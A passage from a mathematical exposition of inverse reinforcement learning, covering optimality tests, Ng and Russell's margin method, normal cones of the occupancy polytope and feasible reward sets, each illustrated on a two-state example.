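(2,move): d + (b + c)/2 − 2c = d − (3c − b)/2.

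A is therefore optimal exactly when

a ≤ (b + c)/2 and d ≤ (3c − b)/2.

The reward (2, 0, 5, 6) passes, since 2 ≤ 5/2 and 6 ≤ 15/2. A is optimal here even though its actions earn less immediately than the alternatives, with 0 instead of 2 in state 1 and 5 instead of 6 in state 2. The reward (3, 0, 5, 6) fails because 3 is greater than 5/2.

### Why one step is enough

Each advantage measures the effect of departing from the policy for one action and then following it again. Another policy may depart many times, and it isn't obvious whether several departures could increase the expected return together when none does alone.

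Shaping shows why they can't. With Φ = V, the shaped reward of each action is its advantage, and every policy's return falls by the same amount. The original policy π now earns 0, so whatever another policy π′ earns is its lead over π:

r·μ′ − r·μ = Σ μ′(s,a) × [advantage of a in s under π],

where μ and μ′ are the occupancy measures of π and π′. This is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof that relies on the same cancellation along a trajectory as the shaping theorem. Frequencies can't be negative, so if no advantage is positive, no policy has a lead over π, whatever the starting distribution.

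If some advantage is positive, a policy that always takes that action in that state does better than π. With the reward (3, 0, 5, 6), state 1 is worth 5 under A. Staying there once before resuming A gains 1/2. Staying there every time, as B does, gains 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so state 1 is worth 6 under B.

This result, the policy improvement theorem, goes back to Howard in 1960. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) point out in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* that the theorem lets us verify that a policy is optimal from its own action values, without comparing it with all other policies.

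When a policy fails the test, its advantages also show how to improve it. Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, calls a state switchable if some action there has a positive advantage. Changing to the best action in one or more switchable states gives a policy that is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. Policy iteration repeats this until no switchable state is left. Under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), for example, policy C earns nothing, and staying in state 2 has an advantage of 1. Switching to that action gives B. Moving out of state 1 now has an advantage of 1, and switching to that action gives A, which passes the test. The steps from C to B and from B to A follow two sides of the kite.

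The test checks optimality in every state, which is too strict for a policy that only has to be optimal from the start state. For example, B fails under (0, 0, 1, 0), even though it is optimal when the agent always begins in state 2. Checking only the states that the policy visits is too lenient. Under (−1, 1, 0, 0), B passes in state 2, because moving would take the agent to state 1, where B would stay and lose 1 at every step. But D, which would leave state 1 immediately, earns 2/3 from state 2, while B earns 0. A correct test for this start has to use the best achievable value of state 1 instead of its value under B.

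### Ties and unique optima

If every action that a deterministic policy doesn't take has a negative advantage, the policy is the only optimal one. Any other policy departs from it in some state, and by the performance difference lemma earns less from that state. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

An unused action with an advantage of 0 ties with the policy's action. Under the reward (5/2, 0, 5, 6), staying in state 1 forever is worth 5, the same as moving to state 2, so both A and B are optimal.

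### Rewards that depend only on the state

Ng and Russell used the test to characterise the rewards R(s) that depend only on the state and make a given deterministic policy optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, go through the derivation. The agent receives R(s) whichever action it takes, so R(s) cancels when one compares actions, and only the value of the next state matters. Let P_a be the transition matrix for taking action a in every state. The policy is optimal if its own actions lead to next states that are worth at least as much on average:

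P_πV ≥ P_aV for every action a,

where the inequality holds separately in each state. Since the policy earns R(s) in state s, its values are V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. Substituting this gives Ng and Russell's theorem: the policy is optimal if and only if

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The matrix that multiplies R depends only on the environment and the policy, so one can compute it in advance. With n states and k actions, the theorem gives n(k − 1) linear inequalities in the n unknowns R(s). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, emphasise that the rewards consistent with an observed policy are exactly those that satisfy this finite list. A reward r(s,a) also gives a finite list of linear inequalities, because V and the advantages are linear in r. The two inequalities for policy A are such a list, and the rewards that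 satisfy them form a cone.

For policy A, the rows of (I − γP_π)⁻¹ are (1, 1) and (0, 2), so V(1) = R(1) + R(2) and V(2) = 2R(2). In both states A leads to state 2 and the other action leads to state 1. Both inequalities therefore say V(2) − V(1) ≥ 0, which simplifies to

R(2) ≥ R(1).

Setting a = b = R(1) and c = d = R(2) in the earlier inequalities gives the same result, that A is optimal whenever R(2) ≥ R(1).

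Policy C needs the opposite, R(1) ≥ R(2). B, which stays in both states, and D, which always moves, need both inequalities, so they are optimal only if R(1) = R(2). Rewards for actions are more flexible. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0) makes B the only optimal policy.

### Degenerate rewards

Constant rewards, including zero, satisfy every inequality for every policy. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes a class of problems in which no non-zero reward makes the observed policy optimal. This class is empty, because any non-zero constant reward makes the policy optimal. In the worst case, as for B and D, only constant rewards do.

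When rewards depend on actions, some degenerate rewards are harder to recognise. For example, the reward (−1/2, 0, −1, −3/2) is the shaping bonus for Φ = (1, 2), so both of A's inequalities hold with equality, even though the reward seems to penalise being in state 2.

### Ng and Russell's margin method

Ng and Russell wanted a reward that clearly favours the observed policy. In each state they took the margin between the policy's action and the next-best action. They then chose the reward that maximises

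Σ [Q(s,π(s)) − max Q(s,a)] − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over states and the maximum runs over the actions the policy doesn't take. The reward must also satisfy the theorem's inequalities and lie between −R_max and R_max in every state. This is a linear program, so standard software can solve it efficiently.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the two additions to the margin, the bound R_max and the penalty λ. Without the bound, no reward would be best, because doubling a reward doubles its margins. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states.

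One can apply the same method to rewards for actions. For policy A, the margins are (b + c)/2 − a in state 1 and (3c − b)/2 − d in state 2, which add up to 2c − a − d. Suppose every reward must lie between −1 and 1. Raising c by 1 gains 2 and costs λ, while lowering a or d from 0 to −1 gains 1 and costs λ. Changing b gains nothing. The method's answer therefore depends on the penalty:

| Penalty λ | Chosen reward (a, b, c, d) |
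|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | (−1, 0, 1, −1) |
| between 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| above 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, there is a critical penalty above which the method returns the zero reward. They suggest searching for a penalty just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward. In this example, that gives (0, 0, 1, 0).

### Experiments with the method

Ng and Russell tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid where only one state had a reward. Alexander (2018) reproduces their figures in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, which show the estimated reward becoming simpler as the penalty increases.

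They also used a continuous version of the grid, where the agent moves about a unit square in noisy steps of length 0.2 and gets a reward of 1 in one corner. The method couldn't assign a separate number to each of infinitely many states, so it built the reward as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions. It also had only sample trajectories from the expert, not the full policy. It started with a random policy and chose the weights that made the expert's expected total reward exceed that policy's by the most. It then found the best policy for the resulting reward, added it to the policies being compared with the expert, and repeated the process. The resulting rewards were reasonable, though the slides from Brown University call the algorithm an important but not very practical first step.

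Zhu and colleagues ran the margin method on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions, where a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 would mean the two were proportional. The policy they computed from it matched the original in 94% of states. The program's constraints make the original policy optimal for the recovered reward, so the mismatches must be ties or rounding errors. Ties are possible because the method maximises the sum of the margins, which allows a few individual margins to be 0.

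A margin of 0 is risky when the transition probabilities are estimates, since a small error can make it negative. Komanduru and Honorio tested this on randomly generated problems, some with 5 states and 5 actions and others with 7 of each. They computed rewards from estimated transitions, then checked whether those rewards satisfied Ng and Russell's inequalities under the true transitions. The margin method succeeded much less often than their own, which requires the left-hand side of every inequality to be at least 1 and then minimises Σ |R(s)|. With enough samples, their method succeeded almost every time. Its guarantee only covers problems where some reward makes the policy the unique optimum.

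### A preference among solutions

The margin method takes the policy and the environment as input, so it returns the same answer whichever of the consistent rewards the agent has. Suppose the true reward in the two-state example is (2, 0, 5, 6). The agent follows A, and with a penalty between 1 and 2 the method returns (0, 0, 1, 0). If the task changes to end after one action, the best choice in state 2 under the true reward is to move out, which earns 6 instead of 5, but an agent optimising the recovered reward would stay.

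Komanduru and Honorio describe the large margin and the sparse reward as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution. These choices suited the 5-by-5 grid, because the true reward was zero in all states but one. But an agent's behaviour does not show whether its reward is sparse, or whether it prefers its best action by a wide margin. Later methods use other criteria, such as entropy or a prior distribution over rewards.

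### Incomplete and imperfect behaviour

The theorem assumes that the policy is exactly optimal and that the observer knows all of it. In 2010, Melo and co-authors analysed how the constraints on the reward change when the observer knows only part of the policy or sees a perturbed version of it.

If an observer only sees the agent stay in state 2, the policy could be A or B. A reward is consistent with this if it makes either of them optimal, which works out to

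d ≤ 2c − a and d ≤ (3c − b)/2.

The reward (3, 0, 5, 6), which fails for A, is now possible because it makes B optimal.

Behaviour that pursues several goals in turn can fail to be optimal for any useful reward. Zhu and colleagues simulated a snake on a 48-by-48 grid that chases a target, which jumps to a random place whenever the snake reaches it. The snake may take different actions in the same state at different times, so a single fixed reward estimated from its behaviour is likely to be zero. They assumed the observer could see each jump, split the snake's path at the jumps, and imposed the inequalities only on the states in each segment. The highest estimated reward was then at the target's true location in every segment.

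For demonstrators who are merely close to optimal, Kim and colleagues allow any reward under which the demonstrator's return is within ε of the best possible. The dual linear program, which bounds the best return from above, keeps this condition linear. A reward r qualifies if some v that meets the dual's constraints also satisfies

(1 − γ) Σ p₀(s)v(s) − r·μ ≤ ε,

where μ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), for example, B's return is 1/4 below A's, so this reward can explain B only if ε is at least 1/4.

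## Describing every reward that makes a policy optimal

The advantage test checks one reward at a time. For policy A, it also gave two inequalities, a ≤ (b + c)/2 and d ≤ (3c − b)/2, which hold for exactly the rewards that make A optimal. Such inequalities can be used to check a reward, but they don't show how to construct one. Using the geometry of the occupancy polytope, we can generate every reward that makes a given policy optimal, whichever policy we choose.

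### The normal cone

The normal cone at a point μ of the polytope is the set of rewards that no other point scores higher on:

N(μ) = {r : r·μ′ ≤ r·μ for every μ′ in the polytope}.

Since r·μ is the return, r makes μ optimal exactly when r lies in the normal cone at μ. IRL papers usually call the set of such rewards the feasible reward set. Kim and colleagues define theirs as the part of the normal cone where the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1.

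The set is a cone because multiplying r by a non-negative number keeps every inequality true. The inequalities also hold for the sum of any two rewards in the set, so a policy that is optimal for each of two rewards is optimal for their sum. Checking membership from the definition only requires comparing μ with the corners of the polytope, since every other point is a mixture of corners.

Rewards in the two-state example have four entries, but the kite is flat, so one can draw its normal cones on paper. Let m₁ and m₂ be the frequencies of (1,move) and (2,move), the coordinates in which A is at (1/4, 0), B at (0, 0), C at (0, 1/4) and D at (1/2, 1/2). The flow constraints give μ(1,stay) = 1/2 − 2m₁ + m₂ and μ(2,stay) = 1/2 + m₁ − 2m₂. The return under the reward (a, b, c, d) is therefore

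(a + c)/2 + (b + c − 2a)m₁ + (a + d − 2c)m₂.

The first term is the same for every policy. The other two terms define an arrow (p, q), where p = b + c − 2a and q = a + d − 2c. The best policy is the point of the kite furthest in that direction.

Two sides of the kite meet at A. One runs left to B, and the other runs in the direction (1, 2) to D. A is furthest along the arrow if the arrow makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with both sides, which means p ≥ 0 and p + 2q ≤ 0. These arrows fill the wedge between (0, −1), which points straight down, and (2, −1), which points right and slightly down. Each of the other corners has its own wedge, and the four wedges together cover the plane.

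| Corner | Arrows in its wedge | The same conditions on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | p ≥ 0 and p + 2q ≤ 0 | a ≤ (b + c)/2 and d ≤ (3c − b)/2 |
| B | p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0 | b ≤ 2a − c and d ≤ 2c − a |
| C | q ≥ 0 and 2p + q ≤ 0 | c ≤ (a + d)/2 and b ≤ (3a − d)/2 |
| D | p + 2q ≥ 0 and 2p + q ≥ 0 | a ≤ (2b + d)/3 and c ≤ (b + 2d)/3 |

Every condition in the last column is an upper limit on the reward of an action that the policy doesn't take.

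The rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 5, 6) have the same arrow, (1, −2), which lies in A's wedge. The reward (3, 0, 5, 6) has the arrow (−1, −1), which lies in B's wedge. Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it leaves the arrow unchanged. Each arrow therefore corresponds to a plane of rewards, and A's cone in the four-dimensional reward space is its wedge extended along the two shaping directions.

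### Deriving the recipe from duality

As the wedge suggests, every reward in the cone can be made by shaping the zero reward and then lowering the rewards of actions the policy doesn't use. The proof uses the dual linear program, which bounds the return from above with one number v(s) for each state.

Take any reward r and any v that satisfies the dual's constraints, v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′). Write w(s,a) for the amount by which each constraint holds with room to spare:

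w(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) − r(s,a) ≥ 0.

Multiply this equation by μ′(s,a), for any μ′ in the polytope, and add over all pairs. The flow constraints collapse the terms in v, as they did in the derivation of the dual, and leave

r·μ′ = (1 − γ) Σ p₀(s)v(s) − Σ w(s,a)μ′(s,a).

The first term on the right is the dual's bound. The second is what a policy with occupancy measure μ′ loses by taking actions with positive w.

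Now suppose μ is optimal for r. By strong duality, some v makes the bound equal to the best achievable return, which is r·μ. (The best achievable values from each state are one such v.) For this v, the sum of w(s,a)μ(s,a) must be 0. None of its terms is negative, so each of them is 0, and w(s,a) = 0 wherever μ(s,a) is positive. Rearranging the definition of w then gives

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) − w(s,a),

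where w is non-negative everywhere and 0 on every pair that μ uses.

The converse is easier. If r has this form for some v and w, then μ loses nothing and every other μ′ loses at least nothing, so r·μ′ ≤ r·μ. The form therefore describes the whole cone. Let e(s,a) be the reward that is 1 for the pair (s,a) and 0 for every other pair. Then

N(μ) = U + all non-negative combinations of −e(s,a) over the pairs with μ(s,a) = 0,

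where U, the shaping subspace, contains every reward of the form v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′).

A reward function makes a given policy optimal exactly when it has the form R(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) − c(s,a), where the sum is over next states s′. Here v(s) can be any number for each state, and c(s,a) is 0 for actions the policy uses and any nonnegative number for the others. The terms in v alone make all policies equally good, so the policy stays optimal when c lowers the rewards of actions it doesn't use.

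### Values and advantages

When the policy visits every state, v is its value function V, and w is its advantage function with the sign reversed, w(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a). On the state-action pairs the policy uses, w is 0, so v(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′). Averaging over the policy's actions in each state gives v = r_π + γP_πv, and V is the only solution to this equation. Each reward in the cone therefore has only one such decomposition.

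The formula for the cone is then the definition of the advantage, rearranged:

r(s,a) = [V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)] + advantage of a in s.

Shaping a reward with the potential Φ = V turns it into the policy's advantages. The recipe reverses this, starting from advantages of 0 for the policy's own actions and 0 or less for all others. It then undoes the shaping by applying the potential −V, where V can be chosen freely, so the signs in the bracket are the opposite of those in a shaping bonus.

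For policy A, U consists of the combinations of two rewards, one for each state:

- (1/2, 1, 0, −1/2), which comes from v = (1, 0)
- (0, −1/2, 1/2, 1), which comes from v = (0, 1).

Policy A doesn't use (1,stay) or (2,move), so the reductions fall on the first and last entries. Writing v₁ and v₂ for the values, and w₁ and w₂ for the reductions, every reward in the cone has the entries

a = v₁/2 − w₁

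b = v₁ − v₂/2

c = v₂/2

d = v₂ − v₁/2 − w₂.

The third equation gives v₂ = 2c, and the second then gives v₁ = b + c. These are A's values. Substituting them into the other two equations gives w₁ = (b + c)/2 − a and w₂ = (3c − b)/2 − d. Neither reduction can be negative, so a ≤ (b + c)/2 and d ≤ (3c − b)/2, the same inequalities as from the advantage test.

The reward (2, 0, 5, 6) gives the values (5, 10), and (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (1, 2). The reductions are 1/2 and 3/2 for both rewards, so they share an arrow.

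The recipe also produces rewards that few people would guess from watching A. Take v = (4, −2), w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 3. The reward is (2, 5, −1, −7), so the agent loses 1 at every step it stays in state 2, yet going there and staying forever, as A does, is still optimal. The move to state 2 earns 5, and the later losses add up to only 1 after discounting, so state 1 is worth 4. Staying in state 1 forever is also worth 4. Leaving state 2 would lose the agent 7, which is more than it could recover by returning to state 1.

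### The explicit formula in inverse reinforcement learning

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, give a formula of the same kind. A reward makes the policy π optimal in every state if and only if there are numbers V(s) and non-negative numbers ζ(s,a) for which

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − ζ(s,a) × [1 if π(a|s) = 0, otherwise 0].

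They derive their formula from Ng and Russell's condition on the advantages, not from duality. It allows reward reductions for actions with π(a|s) = 0, while the cone allows them for state-action pairs with μ(s,a) = 0. The two agree when the policy visits every state. In a state the policy never visits, μ is 0 even for the actions it would take there, so the cone allows more rewards.

Metelli and colleagues point out that the policy affects only the reductions, and the environment affects only the rest of the formula.

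When a task lasts a fixed number of steps, the values depend on how many steps remain. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the formula to this finite-horizon case, with separate values and reductions for each step. There is no next state to value after the last step, so the policy's action at that step only needs to have the highest immediate reward.

The same formula covers policies that randomise. Suppose the agent in the two-state example always stays in state 2 but randomises between staying and moving in state 1. Its occupancy measure is on the side of the kite between A and B, and (2,move) is the only unused pair. The reduction w₁ has to be 0, so the reward must satisfy a = (b + c)/2 and d ≤ (3c − b)/2. In the picture, the wedge shrinks to the arrows pointing straight down.

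It makes no difference whether the agent moves out of state 1 with probability 0.01 or 0.99. As Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) explain in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, what matters is whether the policy plays an action, not how often, because an optimal policy plays only optimal actions. If a policy uses every action in every state, there is nothing left to reduce and its cone is U alone. The only rewards that make it optimal are those for which every policy is optimal. (This changes for an agent that earns a bonus for randomising.)

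### Errors in the estimated environment

In practice an observer often has to estimate the transition probabilities. The explicit formula shows how far an estimate can move the rewards. Given a reward from the true set, keep its V and its reductions but put the estimated probabilities P̂ into the formula. If the observer knows the policy, the result makes it optimal in the estimated environment and differs from the original reward by at most

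γ |Σ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)]V(s′)|

for each pair. Metelli and colleagues prove a bound with this term and a second one for errors about the policy.

Suppose, for example, that the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 0) and that the observer wrongly believes moving out of state 1 fails with probability ε, leaving the agent in place. With V = (1, 2) as before, the reward for (1,move) becomes 1 − 1/2 · [ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 2] = ε/2, and the other three rewards stay the same. So (0, ε/2, 1, 0) makes A optimal in the environment the observer imagines, and it differs from the true reward only slightly when ε is small.

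Errors about the policy have less symmetrical effects. If the demonstrator sometimes stays and sometimes moves in state 1, an observer who has only seen it move will compute the cone of A. This cone contains all the rewards that fit the true policy, but also many that don't, such as (0, 0, 1, 0). The observer has to identify only one of the demonstrator's actions in each state to keep every reward that fits, but all of them to exclude every reward that doesn't.

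When the observer restricts the form of the reward, a small change to the reward may not be enough to correct for a small error in the estimated environment. In an example by Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, rewards depend only on the state, and the demonstrator's action leads to a good state with probability 1/2 + ε/4 and to a bad one otherwise. The observer estimates this probability as 1/2 − ε/4. If the alternative is an action with even odds, the demonstrator's choice is optimal in the true environment only if the good state's reward is at least as high as the bad state's. In the estimated environment, it is optimal only if the bad state's reward is at least as high as the good state's. With rewards between −1 and 1, some reward function that fits the true environment is therefore at least 1 away from every reward function that fits the estimated one, however small ε is. If rewards could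 depend on the action, a small bonus for the demonstrator's action would make it optimal in the estimated environment too.

They also show how much data the unrestricted problem needs. Consider a task with H steps, n states and k actions, where the observer can sample any action in any state. Estimating the whole feasible set to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes a number of samples of the order of

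H³nk[n + log(1/δ)]/ε²

in the worst case. Sampling every pair equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors.

### States the policy never visits

*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) describes how policies that differ only in states they never reach map to a single point of the polytope. These policies therefore have the same normal cone.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example always starts in state 1 and stays there. Policies B and C both do this, and their common occupancy measure is (1, 0, 0, 0). Three pairs are now unused, so the recipe allows reductions on all of them:

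a = v₁/2

b ≤ v₁ − v₂/2

c ≤ v₂/2

d ≤ v₂ − v₁/2.

The first line fixes v₁ = 2a, the value of staying in state 1 forever. No equation fixes v₂. It has to be at least 2c and at least a + d, but no more than 4a − 2b. A suitable v₂ exists exactly when both lower limits are below or equal to the upper one, which means

b + c ≤ 2a and 2b + d ≤ 3a.

These inequalities rule out two ways of doing better. An agent that leaves state 1 and stays in state 2 forever earns b + c, and one that leaves, comes straight back and stays earns b + d/2 + a/2. Neither total can exceed 2a. With a = 1 and b = 0, for instance, c can be anything up to 2 and d anything up to 3. Neither c nor d has a lower limit, and the inequalities do not compare them, so they do not determine which action would be better in state 2.

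The number v₂ is no longer the value of the policy in state 2, since the occupancy measure doesn't determine what the policy would do there. It can be anything from the best achievable value of state 2, which is the larger of 2c and a + d, up to the level at which leaving state 1 would be as good as staying. (If no policy can reach a state at all, the rewards there are completely free, because they never enter anyone's return.)

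Requiring optimality in every state would give a smaller set. For B, which also stays in state 2, the reward must also satisfy d ≤ 2c − a. The reward (1, 0, 0, 0) fails this condition, because an agent placed in state 2 should go back to state 1. For C, which leaves state 2, the extra condition is instead d ≥ 2c − a. Every reward in the cone satisfies at least one of the two conditions, so the cone is the union of the two smaller sets. The same holds in general, because if a policy is optimal from the start, replacing its behaviour in the unvisited states with the best available makes it optimal everywhere.

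Research on feasible sets began with the stricter requirement. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) argue that this requirement is unnecessary if the aim is to train an agent that earns the highest return from the initial state. They use a relaxed definition instead, and the resulting set matches the normal cone. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) also adopts the relaxed definition, under which an observer doesn't need to know what the demonstrator would do in states it never reaches.

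The observer still needs to know where the unused actions lead, because the cone is defined by comparing the policy with its alternatives. A fixed set of recordings may not show this, so Lazzati and colleagues compute two sets of rewards. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit the behaviour under every transition law consistent with the data, and the larger set contains those that fit it under at least one such law.

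For an agent that starts in state 1 and stays there, recordings of the agent alone reveal nothing about the other three pairs. Moving could lead to state 2 or straight back to state 1, and state 2 could be a trap or a place that the agent leaves at once. Working through the possibilities gives two conditions:

b ≤ a and b + max(c, d) ≤ 2a.

The first condition covers the case where moving leads back to state 1, and the second covers the case where it leads to a state 2 that can't be left. Rewards that satisfy both conditions are in the smaller set, and rewards that satisfy at least one are in the larger set. The true cone lies between the two sets. For example, the reward (1, 0, 0, 3) is in the true cone and the larger set but not in the smaller set, because leaving state 1 would be worthwhile if the action that earns 3 could be repeated forever.

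### Safety constraints

A demonstrator may have to respect limits while collecting reward. For example, a driver may want to arrive quickly but keep the risk of an accident below some level. Such a limit has the form ψ·μ ≤ β, where ψ(s,a) measures how unsafe action a is in state s and β is the largest total allowed. The limit removes the part of the polytope where ψ·μ > β. A policy on the resulting boundary, where ψ·μ = β, can be optimal because the limit rules out every better policy.

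Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the normal cone of the remaining piece has the same two parts as before, plus all non-negative combinations of the cost vectors ψ whose limits the policy reaches exactly. Their theorem also covers agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomising.

The duality argument needs only one more term. Suppose a reward has the form

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) − w(s,a) + λψ(s,a),

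with w as before and λ ≥ 0. The return of any permitted μ′ is then a constant, minus its losses from w, plus λ(ψ·μ′). Since ψ·μ′ can't exceed β, no permitted policy does better than one that has no losses and reaches the limit. A limit that the policy doesn't reach makes no difference to its cone, because the polytope looks the same as before in the immediate neighbourhood of the policy.

In the two-state example with the uniform start, suppose the agent may spend at most half of its discounted time staying in state 2, so that μ(2,stay) ≤ 1/2. This rules out A, where μ(2,stay) = 3/4. The constraint cuts the kite along a line from B to a new corner on the side between A and D. The occupancy measure at this corner is (0, 1/3, 1/2, 1/6), so the agent always moves out of state 1 and stays in state 2 with probability 3/4.

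The only unused pair is (1,stay), and the cost vector is (0, 0, 1, 0). Solving for v, w and λ as before gives w = (2b + d)/3 − a and λ = c − (b + 2d)/3, so the cone consists of the rewards with

a ≤ (2b + d)/3 and c ≥ (b + 2d)/3.

In state 2, the agent may prefer staying to leaving by any amount, since it already stays as often as the limit allows. Without the limit, randomising there would be optimal only if the agent were indifferent between the two, so the second condition would be an equation. If both conditions hold strictly, this randomising policy is the only optimal one. That can't happen without a limit, because some deterministic policy is then always optimal.

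An observer who overlooks the limit can badly misjudge the reward. The reward (0, 0, 1, 0) is in the cone with λ = 1, but it doesn't explain the behaviour without a limit. The reward minus λψ does, and it equals (0, 0, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0) = 0. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a smaller example with one state and two actions, worth 0 and 1, where the agent may choose the better action at most 3/4 of the time. Subtracting the multiplier times the cost again leaves the zero reward, for which all policies are optimal, including those that break the limit.

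### Testing and searching with a linear program

To test whether a reward r is in the normal cone at μ, look for one number v(s) per state that satisfies

v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) = r(s,a) for every pair with μ(s,a) > 0

v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) ≥ r(s,a) for every pair with μ(s,a) = 0.

This is a linear program with no objective. With 20 states and 5 actions, it has 20 unknowns and 100 conditions, and standard algorithms solve such programs in time that grows polynomially with their size. Lazzati and colleagues list efficient membership checks of this kind among the requirements for a useful description of the feasible set. Kim and colleagues write the same test with inequalities for all state-action pairs and the single equation (1 − γ) Σ p₀(s)v(s) = r·μ, which forces equality wherever μ is positive.

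If the policy visits every state, the equations determine v, and the program reduces to the advantage test. The program is more useful when the policy leaves some states unvisited, because the advantage test can then give the wrong answer. For example, suppose an agent starts in state 2 and stays there, under the reward (−1, 1, 0, 0). The equation for (2,stay) gives v₂ = 0. The inequality for (1,move) then requires v₁ ≥ 1, while the one for (2,move) requires v₁ ≤ 0. No v satisfies both, so staying in state 2 isn't optimal. The program gives this answer without our having to find the best policy for state 1 first.

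The conditions are linear in both r and v, so one can also treat the reward as unknown and search the cone for the reward that is best by some linear criterion. For example, a designer might ask how large a bonus b for leaving state 1 can be before A stops being optimal under the reward (0, b, 1, 0). Maximising b gives the threshold of 3 found earlier, and minimising it gives −1, so A remains optimal until the penalty for leaving state 1 exceeds 1, at which point staying there becomes better.

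A designer can also look for the smallest change that fixes a reward that gives the wrong behaviour. For example, the reward (3, 0, 5, 6) doesn't make A optimal. If the designer minimises the largest change to any entry, the program gives a minimum of 1/4, which is achieved by, for instance, the reward (2.75, 0.25, 5.25, 6).

Some searches, such as Ng and Russell's, need a bound on the rewards. Kim and colleagues bound them by requiring that they be non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes no preferences between policies, since adding a constant and rescaling bring any reward into this form. For example, (−1, 0, 1, −1) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 0).

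Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, suggest choosing the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrator's return and that of another policy, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. This excludes the zero reward whenever a positive gap is possible. In the two-state example, the uniformly random policy has the occupancy measure (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), so A's lead over it is

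(2c − a − d)/4.

This is a quarter of the sum of margins in Ng and Russell's method. If all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the largest gap is 1, with a = −1, c = 1 and d = −1. The reward b for leaving state 1 can still be anything from −1 to 1, so the answer depends on which solution the software returns.

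## Measuring how many rewards fit a policy

Every policy is optimal for infinitely many rewards, because its normal cone contains the shaping subspace U. The cones still differ in size. One can compare them by dimension, by how they fit together in reward space, or by the probability that a randomly drawn reward lands in each.

### Dimension

If a policy visits every state, its cone has dimension

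|S| + the number of state-action pairs the policy doesn't use,

where |S| is the number of states. Each reward in the cone comes from exactly one choice of a value v(s) for every state and a non-negative reduction w(s,a) for every unused pair, so the dimension is the number of these free choices.

A deterministic policy uses one action in each state. With k actions per state it leaves |S|(k − 1) pairs unused, so its cone has dimension |S|k, the same as the whole space of rewards. For a policy that uses every action, the cone is only U, which has dimension |S|. In the two-state example:

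| Policy | Place on the kite | Unused pairs | Dimension of the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic | corner | 2 | 4 |
| randomises in one state | side | 1 | 3 |
| randomises in both states | interior | 0 | 2 |

The formula should count only the states the policy visits. If an agent always starts in state 1 and stays there, three unused state-action pairs plus one visited state give 4. Counting both states would give 5, but only four dimensions are available.

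A cone of lower dimension has no volume, so a reward drawn from any distribution with a density makes only one corner of the polytope optimal with probability 1.

### The normal fan

The cones of all the polytope's faces form its normal fan. The kite has nine faces (four corners, four sides and the kite itself), so its fan has nine cones. When each reward is drawn as an arrow (p, q), these cones are the four wedges, the four rays that separate them, and the origin, which represents U.

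Rewards on a shared boundary, such as the ray between the wedges of A and B, make both neighbouring policies optimal. A and C are opposite corners, so their wedges share no such ray. If a reward makes both A and C optimal, it also makes their midpoint optimal. That midpoint lies inside the kite, where a linear function can reach its maximum only if it is constant over the whole kite. The cones of A and C therefore share only U.

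Most rewards lie some distance from a boundary, so a small enough change doesn't affect which policy is optimal. For the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), policy A stays optimal as long as b + c − 2a ≥ 0 and 3c − b − 2d ≥ 0. These expressions start at 1 and 3, and if no entry changes by more than ε, they fall by at most 4ε and 6ε. A therefore stays optimal for any ε up to 1/4.

Near a boundary, a tiny change in the reward can change which policy is optimal. Raising a from 2.49 to 2.51 in the reward (a, 0, 5, 6) changes the optimal policy from A to B, so the agent in state 1 stays forever instead of leaving at once. But the return hardly changes. If no entry of the reward changes by more than ε, no policy's r·μ changes by more than ε, so the old policy's return is at most 2ε below the new best.

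### Rewards that change over time

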